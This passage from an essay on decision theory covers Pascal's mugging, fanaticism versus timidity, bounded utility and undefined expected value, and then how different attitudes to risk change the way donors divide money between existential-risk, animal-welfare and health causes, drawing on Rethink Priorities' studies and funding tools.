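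Pascal could resist by believing larger promises less. If he thinks the mugger is at most a tenth as likely to keep a promise ten times as large, the mugger gains nothing by raising the offer. Pascal could also reason that some other stranger might be just as likely to reward him for refusing. These are good reasons to doubt the mugger's numbers, but they would not help Pascal if he knew the chance really was one in a quadrillion.

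### A chain of small trades

Rejecting fanaticism has implications that are hard to accept. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9 per cent. Each further swap multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

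| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 90.5% |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 36.8% |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | 0.0045% |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Every trade looks excellent, but someone who accepts all 50,000 will almost certainly die that night. Anyone with transitive preferences who thinks each ticket is better than the one before must prefer the last ticket to the first. That is fanaticism, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness. The alternative, which they call timidity, is to refuse some trade along the chain, however many years the devil adds.

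The only other option is to give up transitivity and say that each trade is an improvement but the last ticket is worse than the first. Someone with these preferences would pay to swap the last ticket for the first and could then repeat the series. Beckstead and Thomas mostly set this option aside, though the philosopher Larry Temkin has taken it seriously.

The chain also works for threats. Suppose the tickets bring years of suffering, and each swap makes the suffering ten times longer but slightly less likely. At some point, someone who is timid about losses must say that the new ticket is no worse, however much longer the suffering lasts, because its probability is slightly lower. Beckstead and Thomas think their objections to timidity are, if anything, stronger here.

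### What a timid person must accept

A timid person might say that even a small fall in the chance of an enormous good is a serious loss. Beckstead and Thomas answer with a case in which the good is already unlikely. A machine has a 10 per cent chance of working, and saves 1,000 people if it does. A new design saves 10,000 people in 99 per cent of the cases where it works, and 999 in the other 1 per cent. The next design raises the 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers the 999 to 998. Each change saves ten times as many people in nearly every case where the machine works, and one fewer in the rest.

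After 1,000 changes, the machine has a 9.9 per cent chance of saving 10^1,003 people and otherwise saves nobody. Someone who thinks this is no better than the original machine must reject at least one of the changes. Choosing different numbers produces a similar case for any timid view.

Timid people must also let their choices depend on places they cannot affect. Suppose there is some chance that a certain number of happy people will exist in another galaxy, whatever we do. One option has a tiny probability of creating the same number here, and can do so only if the distant people do not exist. Another would create a trillion times as many here if the distant people do exist, and is a trillion times more likely to succeed. The second option looks far better. But if we count both galaxies together, it offers a slightly lower chance of a vastly larger population, and timid people sometimes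 refuse such trades.

### Wilkinson's defence and Russell's criticism

*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) accepts the fanatical conclusion. In its main example, a donor can spend $2,000 either to prevent one death from malaria or to fund research into computers made of positronium, a form of matter that may be common in the far future. The research has a minuscule chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible. Wilkinson intuitively favours preventing the death, but experiments suggest that such intuitions are unreliable. In one, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of one in 100 as on evidence with a rate of one in a million. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophic loss.

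These experiments make fanaticism's apparent absurdity less worrying, but they give no positive reason to believe it. Wilkinson argues for it with an example about ancient India. Suppose someone thinks a long shot is no better than a modest sure good, and knows very little about how much happiness there was in the ancient Indus Valley. If their uncertainty is wide enough, adding that unknown amount to both options can make the long shot at least as likely as the sure good to reach any given level of total value, and more likely to reach some levels. Almost everyone agrees that this would make the long shot better.

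Now suppose archaeologists discover exactly how happy the ancient people were. Both options then include the same known amount of happiness, so the person should go back to thinking the long shot is no better than the other option. Wilkinson thinks it would be absurd for the person to favour the long shot today while knowing that any possible discovery would change their mind.

Russell shows that fanatics face the same absurdity. If fanaticism is true, some gambles, like the St Petersburg game, are better than any prize they can yield. If one of two such games has slightly larger prizes, it is the better game. But you can predict that once you learn which prize it yielded, you will wish you could play the other game instead, because every possible prize is finite. The principle that Wilkinson uses against opponents of fanaticism therefore also counts against fanaticism.

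Russell also questions the argument about distant galaxies, which relies on the idea that things we cannot affect should not change which option is better. Let W be the number of happy lives that a St Petersburg game produces, and consider two gambles that also depend on a separate coin toss. Gamble X produces one life if the coin lands heads and 2W − 1 lives if it lands tails, while gamble Y does the reverse. Each gives a 1/2 chance of 1 life, a 1/4 chance of 3, a 1/8 chance of 7 and so on. W offers one more life at each of these probabilities, so it is better than either gamble.

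If distant events are irrelevant, W here and W in another galaxy must be better than X here and Y there. But both pairs always produce the same total, because X and Y together give 1 + (2W − 1) = 2W lives. So the idea that distant events never matter leads to a contradiction, at least if only the number of happy lives counts.

Restricting the idea to gambles with a finite number of outcomes avoids the contradiction and still supports fanaticism, but Russell sees no obvious reason to believe the restricted version without believing the general one. Russell does not claim to know whether fanaticism is true, and concludes that every consistent view is very strange. Wilkinson, in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, replies that one can keep the premises of a related argument despite these objections. Either way, the objections do not affect the chain of trades, because it does not involve distant places.

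Another problem for fanatics is that they must prefer any chance of an infinite good to any finite good, however great. They would already give up the finite good for the same chance of some much larger finite good, and an infinite good is better still. Beckstead and Thomas point out that only conclusive evidence that the infinite good is impossible would persuade fanatics to take a finite one. A fanatical government, for example, could not ignore even the most doubtful promise of eternal life for its citizens.

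### Ignoring small probabilities

In 1714 Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested treating very small probabilities as zero. The philosopher Bradley Monton has defended a version of this proposal, partly because people live only once and make too few choices for rare successes to balance the failures. Wilkinson thinks this argument is more convincing for choices about one's own life than for moral choices, since many people's decisions determine how well the world goes. If ten billion people each took an independent one-in-ten-billion gamble, there would be a 63 per cent chance that at least one succeeded. But gambles on the same technology may not be independent, since every donor who funds positronium computers will fail if such computers cannot work.

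The more basic difficulty is deciding what counts as one outcome. Suppose a government ignores outcomes with probabilities below one in 1,000. In the three-option example, the unfixable danger has a probability of 4 per cent, but advisers could divide it into 50 ways of dying, each with a probability of 0.08 per cent, and the government would ignore them all. The advisers could also divide the good outcome into 1,000 slightly different futures, and the government would have to ignore those too.

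Beckstead and Thomas describe a repair in which the chooser ranks all the outcomes and ignores a fixed fraction at each end, except to break ties. Relabelling outcomes then no longer matters, but tiny differences in probability around the threshold do. If the chance of creating 10⁸⁰ lives is a trillionth of a per cent below the threshold, it ranks no higher than a chance just above the threshold of creating one life. The repair also still allows small probabilities of large prizes to decide the choice. If the threshold is one in 100,000, a probability of 1.1 in 100,000 can outweigh any sure good, given a large enough prize.

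As with repeated exposure to ruin, many risks that each fall below the threshold can add up to a large one. To avoid this, a society would have to judge the risks together, which would require a rule for deciding which ones to group.

### Putting a limit on utility

Economists more often avoid fanaticism by giving utility an upper limit. Suppose the utility of N lives is N / (N + 1 billion), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. If N counts only the people a donor saves, saving 1,000 has a utility of about one in a million. A gamble with a smaller chance of success than that has a lower expected utility, however many lives it could save, so the donor in the opening example saves the 1,000.

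If N counts everyone who ever lives, the donor's choice can depend on people long dead. With about 100 billion people in the past, the donor still saves the 1,000. But if astronomers discovered that 10²⁰ people had once lived in distant galaxies, even 10¹⁵ more lives would add little to the total, so utility would rise almost in proportion to the lives added, and the donor should take the gamble. Wilkinson makes a similar objection using ancient Egypt, following the philosopher Derek Parfit, who used that objection against a different theory.

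A limit can also make people extremely cautious at ordinary odds. Beckstead and Thomas suppose that ten billion years of happy life brings someone very close to the limit. One coin toss gives that many years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. Another gives 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads, and an hour and one second of misery on tails. A person near the limit may have to choose the first, because the extra second counts for more than all the extra years.

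Remote possibilities can still affect decisions when value has an upper limit. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians describe a long and happy past. Further improvements hardly matter if the history is true, because the world's value is already close to the limit, but they matter a good deal if earlier generations faked it. The citizens might therefore do better with an action that helps a few people only if the history is fake than with one that helps everyone if it is true.

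The limit affects choices about extinction less drastically. If 100 billion people have lived before us, the function above makes the entire future, however long, worth at most about 100 billion lives saved today. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point could still be worth a billion lives, but cutting it by one in 10²⁴ would be worth almost nothing.

### Requiring only stochastic dominance

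The philosopher Christian Tarsney has proposed a more permissive rule, under which people may choose any option that no other option stochastically dominates. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach each level of value, and more likely to reach at least one. In the three-option example, delay is more likely than deployment to give at least 92, but only deployment can give 100. Forgoing the technology is the only option certain to give at least 40. No option dominates another, so the government may choose any of them.

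The rule is much more demanding for people who are also uncertain about the value of things they cannot affect. This effect underlies Wilkinson's argument about ancient India, and it resembles Wilkinson's result that background uncertainty makes cautious people choose more as expected value recommends. For example, the background value might follow a two-sided exponential distribution, which peaks in the middle and falls away at the same rate on each side. In that case, a large enough prize with probability p dominates a sure good v once the background value's average distance from the middle reaches roughly v / p.

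| Sure good | Gamble | Background uncertainty needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 lives | 1 in 10 chance of 100,000 lives | about 10,000 lives |
| 1,000 lives | 1 in 10 billion chance of 10¹⁵ lives | about 10¹³ lives |
| 100,000 lives | 1 in 10²⁴ chance of 10³⁵ lives | about 10²⁹ lives |

At ordinary probabilities, a little background uncertainty makes Tarsney's rule agree with expected value. At tiny probabilities, agreement requires enormous uncertainty, and the rule permits people with less to turn the gamble down. This gives a reason to treat the two kinds of case differently without choosing a threshold. But people who care about the whole universe may be that uncertain, and the rule would then require them to take the gamble. What they ought to do would again depend on distant places. For a government that cares only about humanity's future, the rule may give no guidance on the choice the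 government most needs to make.

### When the future has no expected value

All these methods assume that the chooser can describe the possible outcomes well enough to compare them. Wilkinson (2026) argues in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* that for anyone who adds up the value of all lives, the future's expected value may be undefined. The possible gains and losses are both so large that their sum has no definite value, whereas in the dismal theorem the expected value is infinite.

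A simple case is the Pasadena game, which has a half chance of a gain of 2, a quarter chance of a loss of 2, an eighth chance of a gain of 8/3, a sixteenth chance of a loss of 4, and so on. Multiplying each result by its probability gives 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …, which adds up to about 0.69 in that order. Adding the terms in a different order can give any total, and nothing about the game determines the right order.

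To show that real choices may have this problem, Wilkinson models a future in which humanity spreads to places so far apart that no disaster in one can reach another. Each settlement is at least as likely to found a new one as to die out. The total value depends on the combined number of years the settlements last and on whether life in them is good or miserable. Wilkinson approximates the result with a distribution whose density falls in proportion to |v|^(−3/2) at both ends, giving a tail index of one half. A mean exists only when the index is above 1. Here, the good futures contribute plus infinity and the bad ones minus infinity to the expected value, which is therefore undefined.

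The approximation fits best when settlements are exactly as likely to reproduce as to die. If they reproduce faster, there is some chance that they never all die out and that the future has infinite value, a possibility that Wilkinson sets aside. Critics can also doubt that growth could continue forever. Wilkinson answers that giving this model any probability above zero leaves the overall expected value undefined, whatever the other models are. Even saving a child would then be no better than doing nothing, because neither option would have an expected value. Someone who ignores tiny probabilities can reject Wilkinson's answer if they think the model is unlikely enough.

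One solution is a utility function that flattens out for very good and very bad futures. Wilkinson suggests a square root, but with a tail index of one half, it does not flatten quite enough to make the expectation defined. A cube root would work, but it flattens so quickly that it brings back the strong caution that defenders of expected value want to avoid, so Wilkinson looks for a solution that keeps their neutrality about risk.

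Wilkinson's proposal, Invariant Value Theory, is to remove an equal probability from the best and worst ends of an option's distribution, calculate the expected value of what remains, and repeat this while removing less and less. If the result approaches a number, that number is the option's value. An option whose gains and losses are evenly balanced has a value of zero, and also saving a child adds exactly the value of the child's life. To compare options whose results don't approach a number, Wilkinson applies the same procedure to the difference between them, matching the worst part of one with the worst part of the other, and so on up to the best.

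This theory violates the independence axiom, but Wilkinson cites an earlier proof that any theory keeping the axiom must give up another plausible condition. Removing equal amounts from both ends may also seem arbitrary, but Wilkinson replies that only this method always values a symmetrical gamble at its midpoint.

Under this repair, if the future is more likely to be good than bad, any increase in the chance of survival, however slight, is better than any finite benefit to people alive today. A donor could never justify saving 1,000 people if the same money could reduce the probability of extinction by even one in 10²⁴. Wilkinson suspects that every faithful extension of expected value has this result. Someone who rejected the gamble at the start of this section will see that as a reason to reject the repair too.

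### Whether existential risks are cases of this kind

A danger of several per cent is not a tiny probability. Even the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a median of 1 per cent for extinction by 2100. In the three-option example, delay cuts the chance of extinction by six percentage points. With eight billion people alive, that saves 480 million lives in expectation, not counting future generations. People often make sacrifices that will probably turn out to be pointless. In Russell's example, a woman misses her mother's birthday because her cough, though probably an allergy, might be Covid-19, which she could pass to her grandfather.

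One donor's effect on the risk of extinction can still be tiny. Suppose that $10 billion of safety work would cut the risk by one percentage point, and that each dollar reduces it by the same amount. A gift of $1,000 then cuts the risk by one in a billion. That saves eight lives in expectation if we count only people alive today, and ten million if there could be 10¹⁶ people in the future.

Suppose each donor's gift would cut existential risk by one in a billion. Donors who ignore every probability below one in a million would give nothing, although ten million of these gifts would cut the risk by one percentage point. According to a summary of the philosopher Petra Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, discounting small probabilities protects people from Pascal's mugging, but Kosonen argues that it does not defeat the case for giving priority to the far future.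 Donors could apply the threshold to their joint effort instead of to each gift, though this may not satisfy someone who wants to make a difference personally.

A donor who puts a limit on utility can reach the same decision without treating the gifts as a group. Under the function above, with 100 billion people in the past, cutting the risk by one in a billion is worth up to about 100 lives saved today. That is far below ten million, but $1,000 would still be well spent if the assumption about safety work were right. Nobody has good evidence for that assumption, and if the estimate is too high by a factor of 1,000, the 100 lives fall to a tenth of one.

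## Dividing money between causes under different attitudes to risk

A donor who gives $1,000 to work on existential risk will almost certainly change nothing, even if the charity spends the money well. The same gift to a charity that distributes mosquito nets will probably protect some children from malaria. Many people would call the nets the cautious choice, but someone who dreads the end of humanity could say that of the gift to existential risk work, because it makes the worst outcome slightly less likely.

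*How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* (Rethink Priorities, 2023) distinguishes three attitudes that people often confuse. Donors may be averse to the worst states of the world, regardless of their own role in bringing them about. They may be averse to making no difference or doing harm. Or they may be averse to ambiguity, and so avoid acts whose outcomes have unknown probabilities. A donor can have any of these attitudes without the others.

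### How caution can favour either gift

Buchak compares three imaginary programmes that each raise the expected value of the future by 1. Suppose the future has a 10 per cent chance of being terrible, with a value of −100, and a 10 per cent chance of being wonderful, with a value of 100. Otherwise it will be ordinary, with a value of 0. An insurance programme moves one percentage point of probability from the terrible future to the ordinary one. A lottery programme moves one point from the ordinary future to the wonderful one. A steady programme adds 1.25 to the value of the ordinary future.

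A donor with R(p) = p^1.5 can apply this caution to the state of the world or to the difference the programme makes.

| Programme | Gain in expected value | Gain if cautious about the state of the world | Gain if cautious about the difference made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance | 1 | 1.43 | 0.10 |
| Steady | 1 | 1.03 | 0.89 |
| Lottery | 1 | 0.49 | 0.10 |

Someone who cares about the state of the world ranks insurance first, because it helps where things would otherwise go worst. Someone who cares about the difference their money makes ranks the steady programme first, because insurance has a 99 per cent chance of achieving nothing. Work on existential risk resembles the insurance, and a proven health programme resembles the steady programme.

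Buchak finds that when the expected gains are equal, caution about the state of the world never makes a donor prefer the steady programme to both of the others. Ambiguity aversion can produce that preference. For example, if the insurance might reduce the danger by anywhere from zero to two percentage points, a donor who uses the lowest estimate gives it no value. A donor who is averse to both ambiguity and bad states has to weigh the two concerns against each other.

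### The 2023 study

Laura Duffy, who wrote the study for Rethink Priorities, compared several ways to spend $1,000, including mosquito nets, lobbying for road-safety laws, campaigns to persuade companies to stop caging hens, and two ways of improving the lives or deaths of farmed shrimp. She also modelled two hypothetical projects to reduce existential risk. The riskier project had a higher expected benefit, but it was less likely to have any effect and more likely to do harm. One version of each project had effects lasting 100 to 1,000 years, and another had effects lasting 10,000 to 100,000 years.

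Duffy modelled aversion to the worst states by applying Buchak's rule to eight states of the world. These cover every combination of whether hens are sentient and suffering immensely, whether shrimp are, and whether an existential catastrophe destroys the value of the future.

Duffy used two rules to model aversion to making no difference. One applies Buchak's formula to the change that a gift causes. The other, weighted linear utility, gives harmful results extra weight based on the size of the harm rather than only on its rank. Under both rules, an existential-risk project gets credit only when it prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. Under Duffy's remaining method, a project gets credit for any reduction in the probability of catastrophe. Since nobody knows how large that reduction is, the method accounts for ambiguity aversion by giving more weight to the least favourable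 estimates.

The table converts some of the study's revised scores into approximate values per $1,000. In the expected-value column, the unit is a year of healthy human life or its equivalent. The units differ between rules, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

| Project | Expected value | Averse to the worst states | Averse to making no difference | Strongly averse to ambiguity about the effect |
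|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riskier existential-risk project, long-lasting | 100,000 | 20,000 | −200,000 | −130,000 |
| Safer existential-risk project, long-lasting | 40,000 | 8,000 | −6,000 | 25,000 |
| Riskier existential-risk project, shorter-lasting | 1,600 | 200 | −2,000 | −1,300 |
| Safer existential-risk project, shorter-lasting | 630 | 80 | −60 | 320 |
| Campaigns for caged hens | 1,300 | 1,300 | 630 | 630 |
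| Mosquito nets | 20 | 20 | 16 | 16 |

The long-lasting existential-risk projects still rank highest under aversion to the worst states, but the riskier one's lead over the hen campaigns falls from about 80:1 to about 16:1. The hens' suffering is probable and, in this model, enormous, so many of the bad states include it too. This attitude therefore favours existential-risk projects only to the extent that the bad states are bad because of extinction.

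Even a mild aversion to making no difference makes every existential-risk project in the study worse than doing nothing. Suppose donors can either save ten people for certain or take a chance of saving 1,000. Expected value favours the gamble if its chance of success is above 1 per cent. Donors who would require at least 3 per cent should reject all of these projects. If R(p) = p^k, that threshold corresponds to a k of about 1.31. The table uses a threshold of 5 per cent, or a k of about 1.54.

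The scores fall below zero because caution removes nearly all the weight from a tiny chance of success but none from a tiny chance of harm, which is also why Pettigrew's cautious donor turned against survival. Anyone with a k above about 1.05 would turn down a project with a two in a million chance of preventing a catastrophe and a one in a million chance of causing one.

The safer projects do much better when a lower probability of catastrophe counts as an achievement in itself. The long-lasting project is then worth 25,000 even under strong ambiguity aversion, compared with −6,000 when only preventing a catastrophe counts. Donors who say they want to make a difference should therefore decide whether they mean lowering the probability of a catastrophe or actually preventing one.

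Caution also changes rankings within a cause. The road-safety lobbying has about a 24 per cent chance of success and the same expected value as the nets. Under low to moderate aversion to making no difference, the lobbying is worth at most half as much as the nets.

The hen campaigns score well under nearly every rule, but that depends on assumptions about hens' sentience and capacity for welfare. Duffy gives hens a 75 to 95 per cent chance of being sentient and, if they are, an average capacity for welfare equal to 29 per cent of a human's. If that capacity were only 1 to 4 per cent of a human's, the campaigns would be worth less than ten times as much as the nets.

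The figures in the table include corrections made in November 2023. The corrections hardly changed most of the summary scores, but they lowered those of the safer existential-risk projects under weighted linear utility. The long-lasting project's score fell from between −100 and −1,000 to about −6,000, and the shorter-lasting project's score fell from within 10 of zero to about −40.

### From a ranking to a budget

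The study doesn't account for diminishing returns, so a funder who followed its ranking literally would give everything to the top project. Suppose that an extra dollar does half as much good when a cause already has twice as much money. The best split then gives each cause a share proportional to its score. The shares for the safer existential-risk project, the hens and the nets are as follows.

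| Rule | Existential risk (shorter-lasting) | Hens | Nets | Existential risk if the effects are long-lasting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 33% | 66% | 1% | 97% |
| Averse to the worst states | 6% | 93% | 1% | 86% |
| Averse to making no difference | 0% | 98% | 2% | 0% |
| Strongly averse to ambiguity | 33% | 66% | 2% | 97% |

A donor who counts only people gives nothing to the hens. Such a donor gives 97 per cent of the budget to existential risk if they maximise expected value, even if the effects are shorter-lasting, but gives everything to the nets if they are averse to making no difference. How long the effects last can matter as much as the attitude to risk, and nobody can observe whether a project has made humanity safer for 500 years or for 50,000.

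### What the later tools changed

In 2024 Rethink Priorities released two tools for dividing a budget. The Portfolio Builder lets donors vary their attitude to risk and how fast returns diminish. In *Exploring Key Cases with the Portfolio Builder*, Clatterbuck (2024) works through several examples using numbers chosen by intuition to show how the tool works, so the results are not evidence about real charities. The Moral Parliament Tool represents different moral outlooks as delegates who must agree on a budget. In *Navigating donation dilemmas*, Clatterbuck (2025) presents customisable versions for donors who are unsure of their assumptions and for organisations whose members disagree.

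In May 2026 Rethink Priorities (2026) launched the Cross-Cause Fund, which pools gifts and divides them between health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risk. Its model assumes a budget of $200 million and allocates it $2 million at a time, lowering each recipient's score as that recipient gets more. At launch the model had eight risk profiles, ranging from plain expected value to giving significant extra weight to avoiding harm. The fund gives weights to several worldviews, each combining moral and factual assumptions with an attitude to risk, and uses several methods to reach a compromise between them.

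The fund's model also treats doubts about animals differently. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* separates the chance that an animal matters at all from how much it matters if it does. Suppose one chicken has a 50 per cent chance of feeling as much pain as a person, and another certainly feels half as much. Helping them is only a gamble in the first case. If a probability p is given the weight R(p) = p^1.5, helping the first chicken is worth 0.35 times as much as helping a person, and helping the second is worth 0.5 times as much. Another profile discounts the most favourable 2.5 per cent of outcomes. Rethink Priorities says that this threshold is a judgement call and that a different one would have changed the results.

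Nick Laing, a reader of the launch announcement, worried that the researchers' backgrounds were mostly in animal welfare and catastrophic risk, which could influence a model with so many subjective inputs. Marcus Davis replied for Rethink Priorities that publishing the inputs lets critics point to specific mistakes. Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* says that attitudes to risk and beliefs about animals affect the split at least as much as cost-effectiveness does, but that a detailed analysis of how sensitive the split is to its inputs was still in preparation. Webster's *Cross-Cause Fund* reports a first distribution of just over $700,000, so the money involved is still small.

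### When to split a gift

A small donor who maximises expected value should usually give everything to the best charity, because a few hundred dollars will hardly change its returns. Buchak shows when risk aversion justifies splitting the donation.

Suppose you have $200 for medical research. Charities A and B rely on opposing theories of a disease, and each theory has a 50 per cent chance of being right. Every $100 does 2 units of good if the charity's theory is right and 1 unit if it is wrong. Giving everything to one charity produces either 4 units or 2, while giving $100 to each always produces 3. The expected value is 3 either way, but at k = 1.5 the single gift scores 2.71 and the split gift scores 3. If the charities' chances of success were independent, splitting would score 2.77. If both relied on the same theory, splitting would score 2.71, the same as the single gift.

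Ambiguity aversion works similarly, but its effect depends on how the unknown probabilities are related. Suppose A's theory has either a 25 or a 75 per cent chance of being right, and B's has the remaining chance. A donor who judges each option by its lowest expected value scores a gift to either charity at 2.5 and a split gift at 3. But if both charities could have a 25 per cent chance at once, the split gift also scores 2.5.

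These results assume that there is no uncertainty about the rest of the world, or that donors care only about what their own money does. A donor who is cautious about the state of the world as a whole may have reason not to split. If A protects against a disaster that already threatens people, giving everything to A may do the most good. If everyone else gives to A, a cautious donor should give everything to B, because that spreads the total more evenly.

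James Snowden, who has written about whether to support more than one charity, objects that donors should not be risk-averse with other people's welfare. The objection is persuasive when caution worsens every beneficiary's prospects. Suppose a donor can fund a treatment with a 50 per cent chance of saving all 1,000 patients, or one that will certainly save 480, chosen by lottery. A donor with k = 1.5 chooses the second. But the first gives each patient a 50 per cent chance of survival and the second gives each 48 per cent, so patients who care only about their own survival would all prefer the first, however cautious they are.

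Buchak leaves open whether donors should use their own attitude to risk, the recipients' attitude, or some attitude that is right for everyone. Using the recipients' attitude would partly answer Snowden, but it would not justify the donor's choice here, because being cautious would not give any patient a reason to prefer the lower chance.

### Safe for each donor, worse for all

In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) argue that being risk-averse about the difference you make conflicts with benevolence, which they define as preferring one act to another exactly when the first is better for the world. They do not object to maximising the expected difference you make, since that ranks acts the same way as maximising expected value.

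Even a single donor who is cautious about making a difference can choose the act that gives the world a worse prospect. Suppose that if the donor does nothing, the world will be worth 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Act A would make it worth 20 on heads and 10 on tails, and act B would make it worth 10 on heads and 25 on tails. B stochastically dominates A, because it gives the world an even chance of 10 or 25 instead of 10 or 20. But A adds 10 however the coin lands, while B adds nothing on heads and 25 on tails. At k = 1.5, B's difference scores 8.8 and A's scores 10, so the cautious donor chooses A.

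The other argument is about groups of donors. Suppose 1,000 donors can each fund either a safe project that saves 19 people or a risky one that saves 40 or none. A single coin toss decides which half of the risky projects will work, and no donor knows which half theirs is in.

| Choice | Result for one donor | Result if all 1,000 donors choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Safe project | 19 people saved for certain | 19,000 people saved for certain |
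| Risky project | 40 or none, with equal chances | 20,000 people saved for certain |

At k = 1.5 a risky project scores 14.1, so every donor picks the safe one. If they had all picked risky projects, they would certainly have saved 1,000 more people. If the risky projects succeeded or failed independently, choosing them would still save more people about 94 per cent of the time.

A similar problem affects donors who are averse to ambiguity in the difference they make. Suppose one donor bets on red and another on black. They can use an urn with equal numbers of red and black balls, where a win saves 10 people, or one with an unknown mixture, where a win saves 11. If both bet on the same draw, exactly one of them will win. Both may choose the urn with the known mixture, although choosing the unknown mixture would certainly have saved one more person.

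Greaves and colleagues prove that donors who share the same probabilities and maximise the same expected value always have a stable set of choices that avoids such a loss. A critic can reply that group failures do not always come from wanting to make a difference. Greaves and colleagues themselves describe two people who care only about the state of the world, one cautious about risk and one neutral, whose choices also lead to a result certainly worse than one they could have reached. They suggest that the cause is a failure to coordinate attitudes, but admit that the argument is not conclusive. The single-donor case is harder to answer because it does not depend on anyone else's choices.

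Some donors may want to make a difference because it gives their lives meaning. Greaves and colleagues think this motive makes little sense for people who hoped to find that meaning in benevolence, since acting on it would mean choosing a worse prospect for the people they want to help. They do not claim that the motive is always wrong.

### Attempts to repair the idea

St Jules (2024), in *Better difference-making views*, is sympathetic to something like this caution but objects to the usual version because it treats doing nothing as special. Almost any act could set off a chain of events that causes a tornado in one place and prevents one in another. Even if the overall chance of a tornado is the same whether or not they act, a donor who is cautious about the difference they make gives more weight to the tornado they might cause than to the one they might prevent. With enough possibilities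 like this, every act could look worse than doing nothing.

One repair is to discount very large gains as well as very large losses, so that remote harms no longer dominate. Another is to order the outcomes of acting and of not acting from worst to best before comparing them, which removes the tornado problem and the preference for A over B in the coin example. Neither repair reliably prevents the collective loss. A donor who discounts large gains enough still prefers saving 19 lives for certain to an even chance of saving 40, and reordering the outcomes makes no difference when the outcome of not giving is certain.

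A more promising fix compares the two acts with each other in both directions. The risky project is equally likely to save 21 more people than the safe one or 19 fewer, so the safe project is equally likely to save 19 more or 21 fewer. Any function that assigns a higher score to a larger difference then favours the risky project, so all 1,000 donors choose it. However, such methods can favour long shots even more than expected value does. In St Jules's example, they rank a one in a million chance of saving a million people above saving one person for certain. Their rankings can also depend on which other options are available, as with minimax regret.

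Donors can instead be cautious about the difference they make together. All 1,000 would then compare 20,000 lives with 19,000 and choose the risky projects. Greaves and colleagues ask why the group should include only these donors and not everyone who is trying to help. The larger the group, the closer caution about its combined difference comes to caring about the state of the world.

### What a funder can check

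A funder can start by ranking the options under expected value and under each kind of caution, using the same estimates throughout. If one project does well in every ranking, the funder doesn't need to decide which attitude to risk is right. If the rankings differ, the funder should tell donors which attitude it used to set the budget, because a funder could call its budget "risk-averse" whether it spent most of the money on reducing existential risk or none of it.

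The funder should also check whether the ranking changes when gifts are pooled. In the earlier case, 1,000 small projects together cut the chance of extinction from 10 per cent to 9. At k = 1.5, the value of the whole programme depends on how the funder applies the caution.

| How the funder judges the projects | Value, as a share of the value of survival |
|---|---|
| Expected value | 1% |
| Cautious about the state of the world | 1.4% |
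| Cautious about the difference all the projects make together | 0.1% |
| Cautious about each project's difference separately, then added up | 0.003% |

Pooling makes the programme about 30 times more valuable to someone who is risk-averse about the difference they make, but they still value it at a tenth of its expected value. Unlike the donors in the coin-toss case, these funders cannot guarantee a benefit by pooling, because even the whole programme will probably change nothing.

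The Rethink Priorities fund describes its pooled gifts as part of a "megadonor", which accounts for the limit on how much money the best projects can absorb. A funder can apply the same idea to risk by judging the combined effect of everyone who supports the same work, including through other funds. Otherwise, several large funds could each choose the safe project and repeat the individual donors' mistake on a larger scale.
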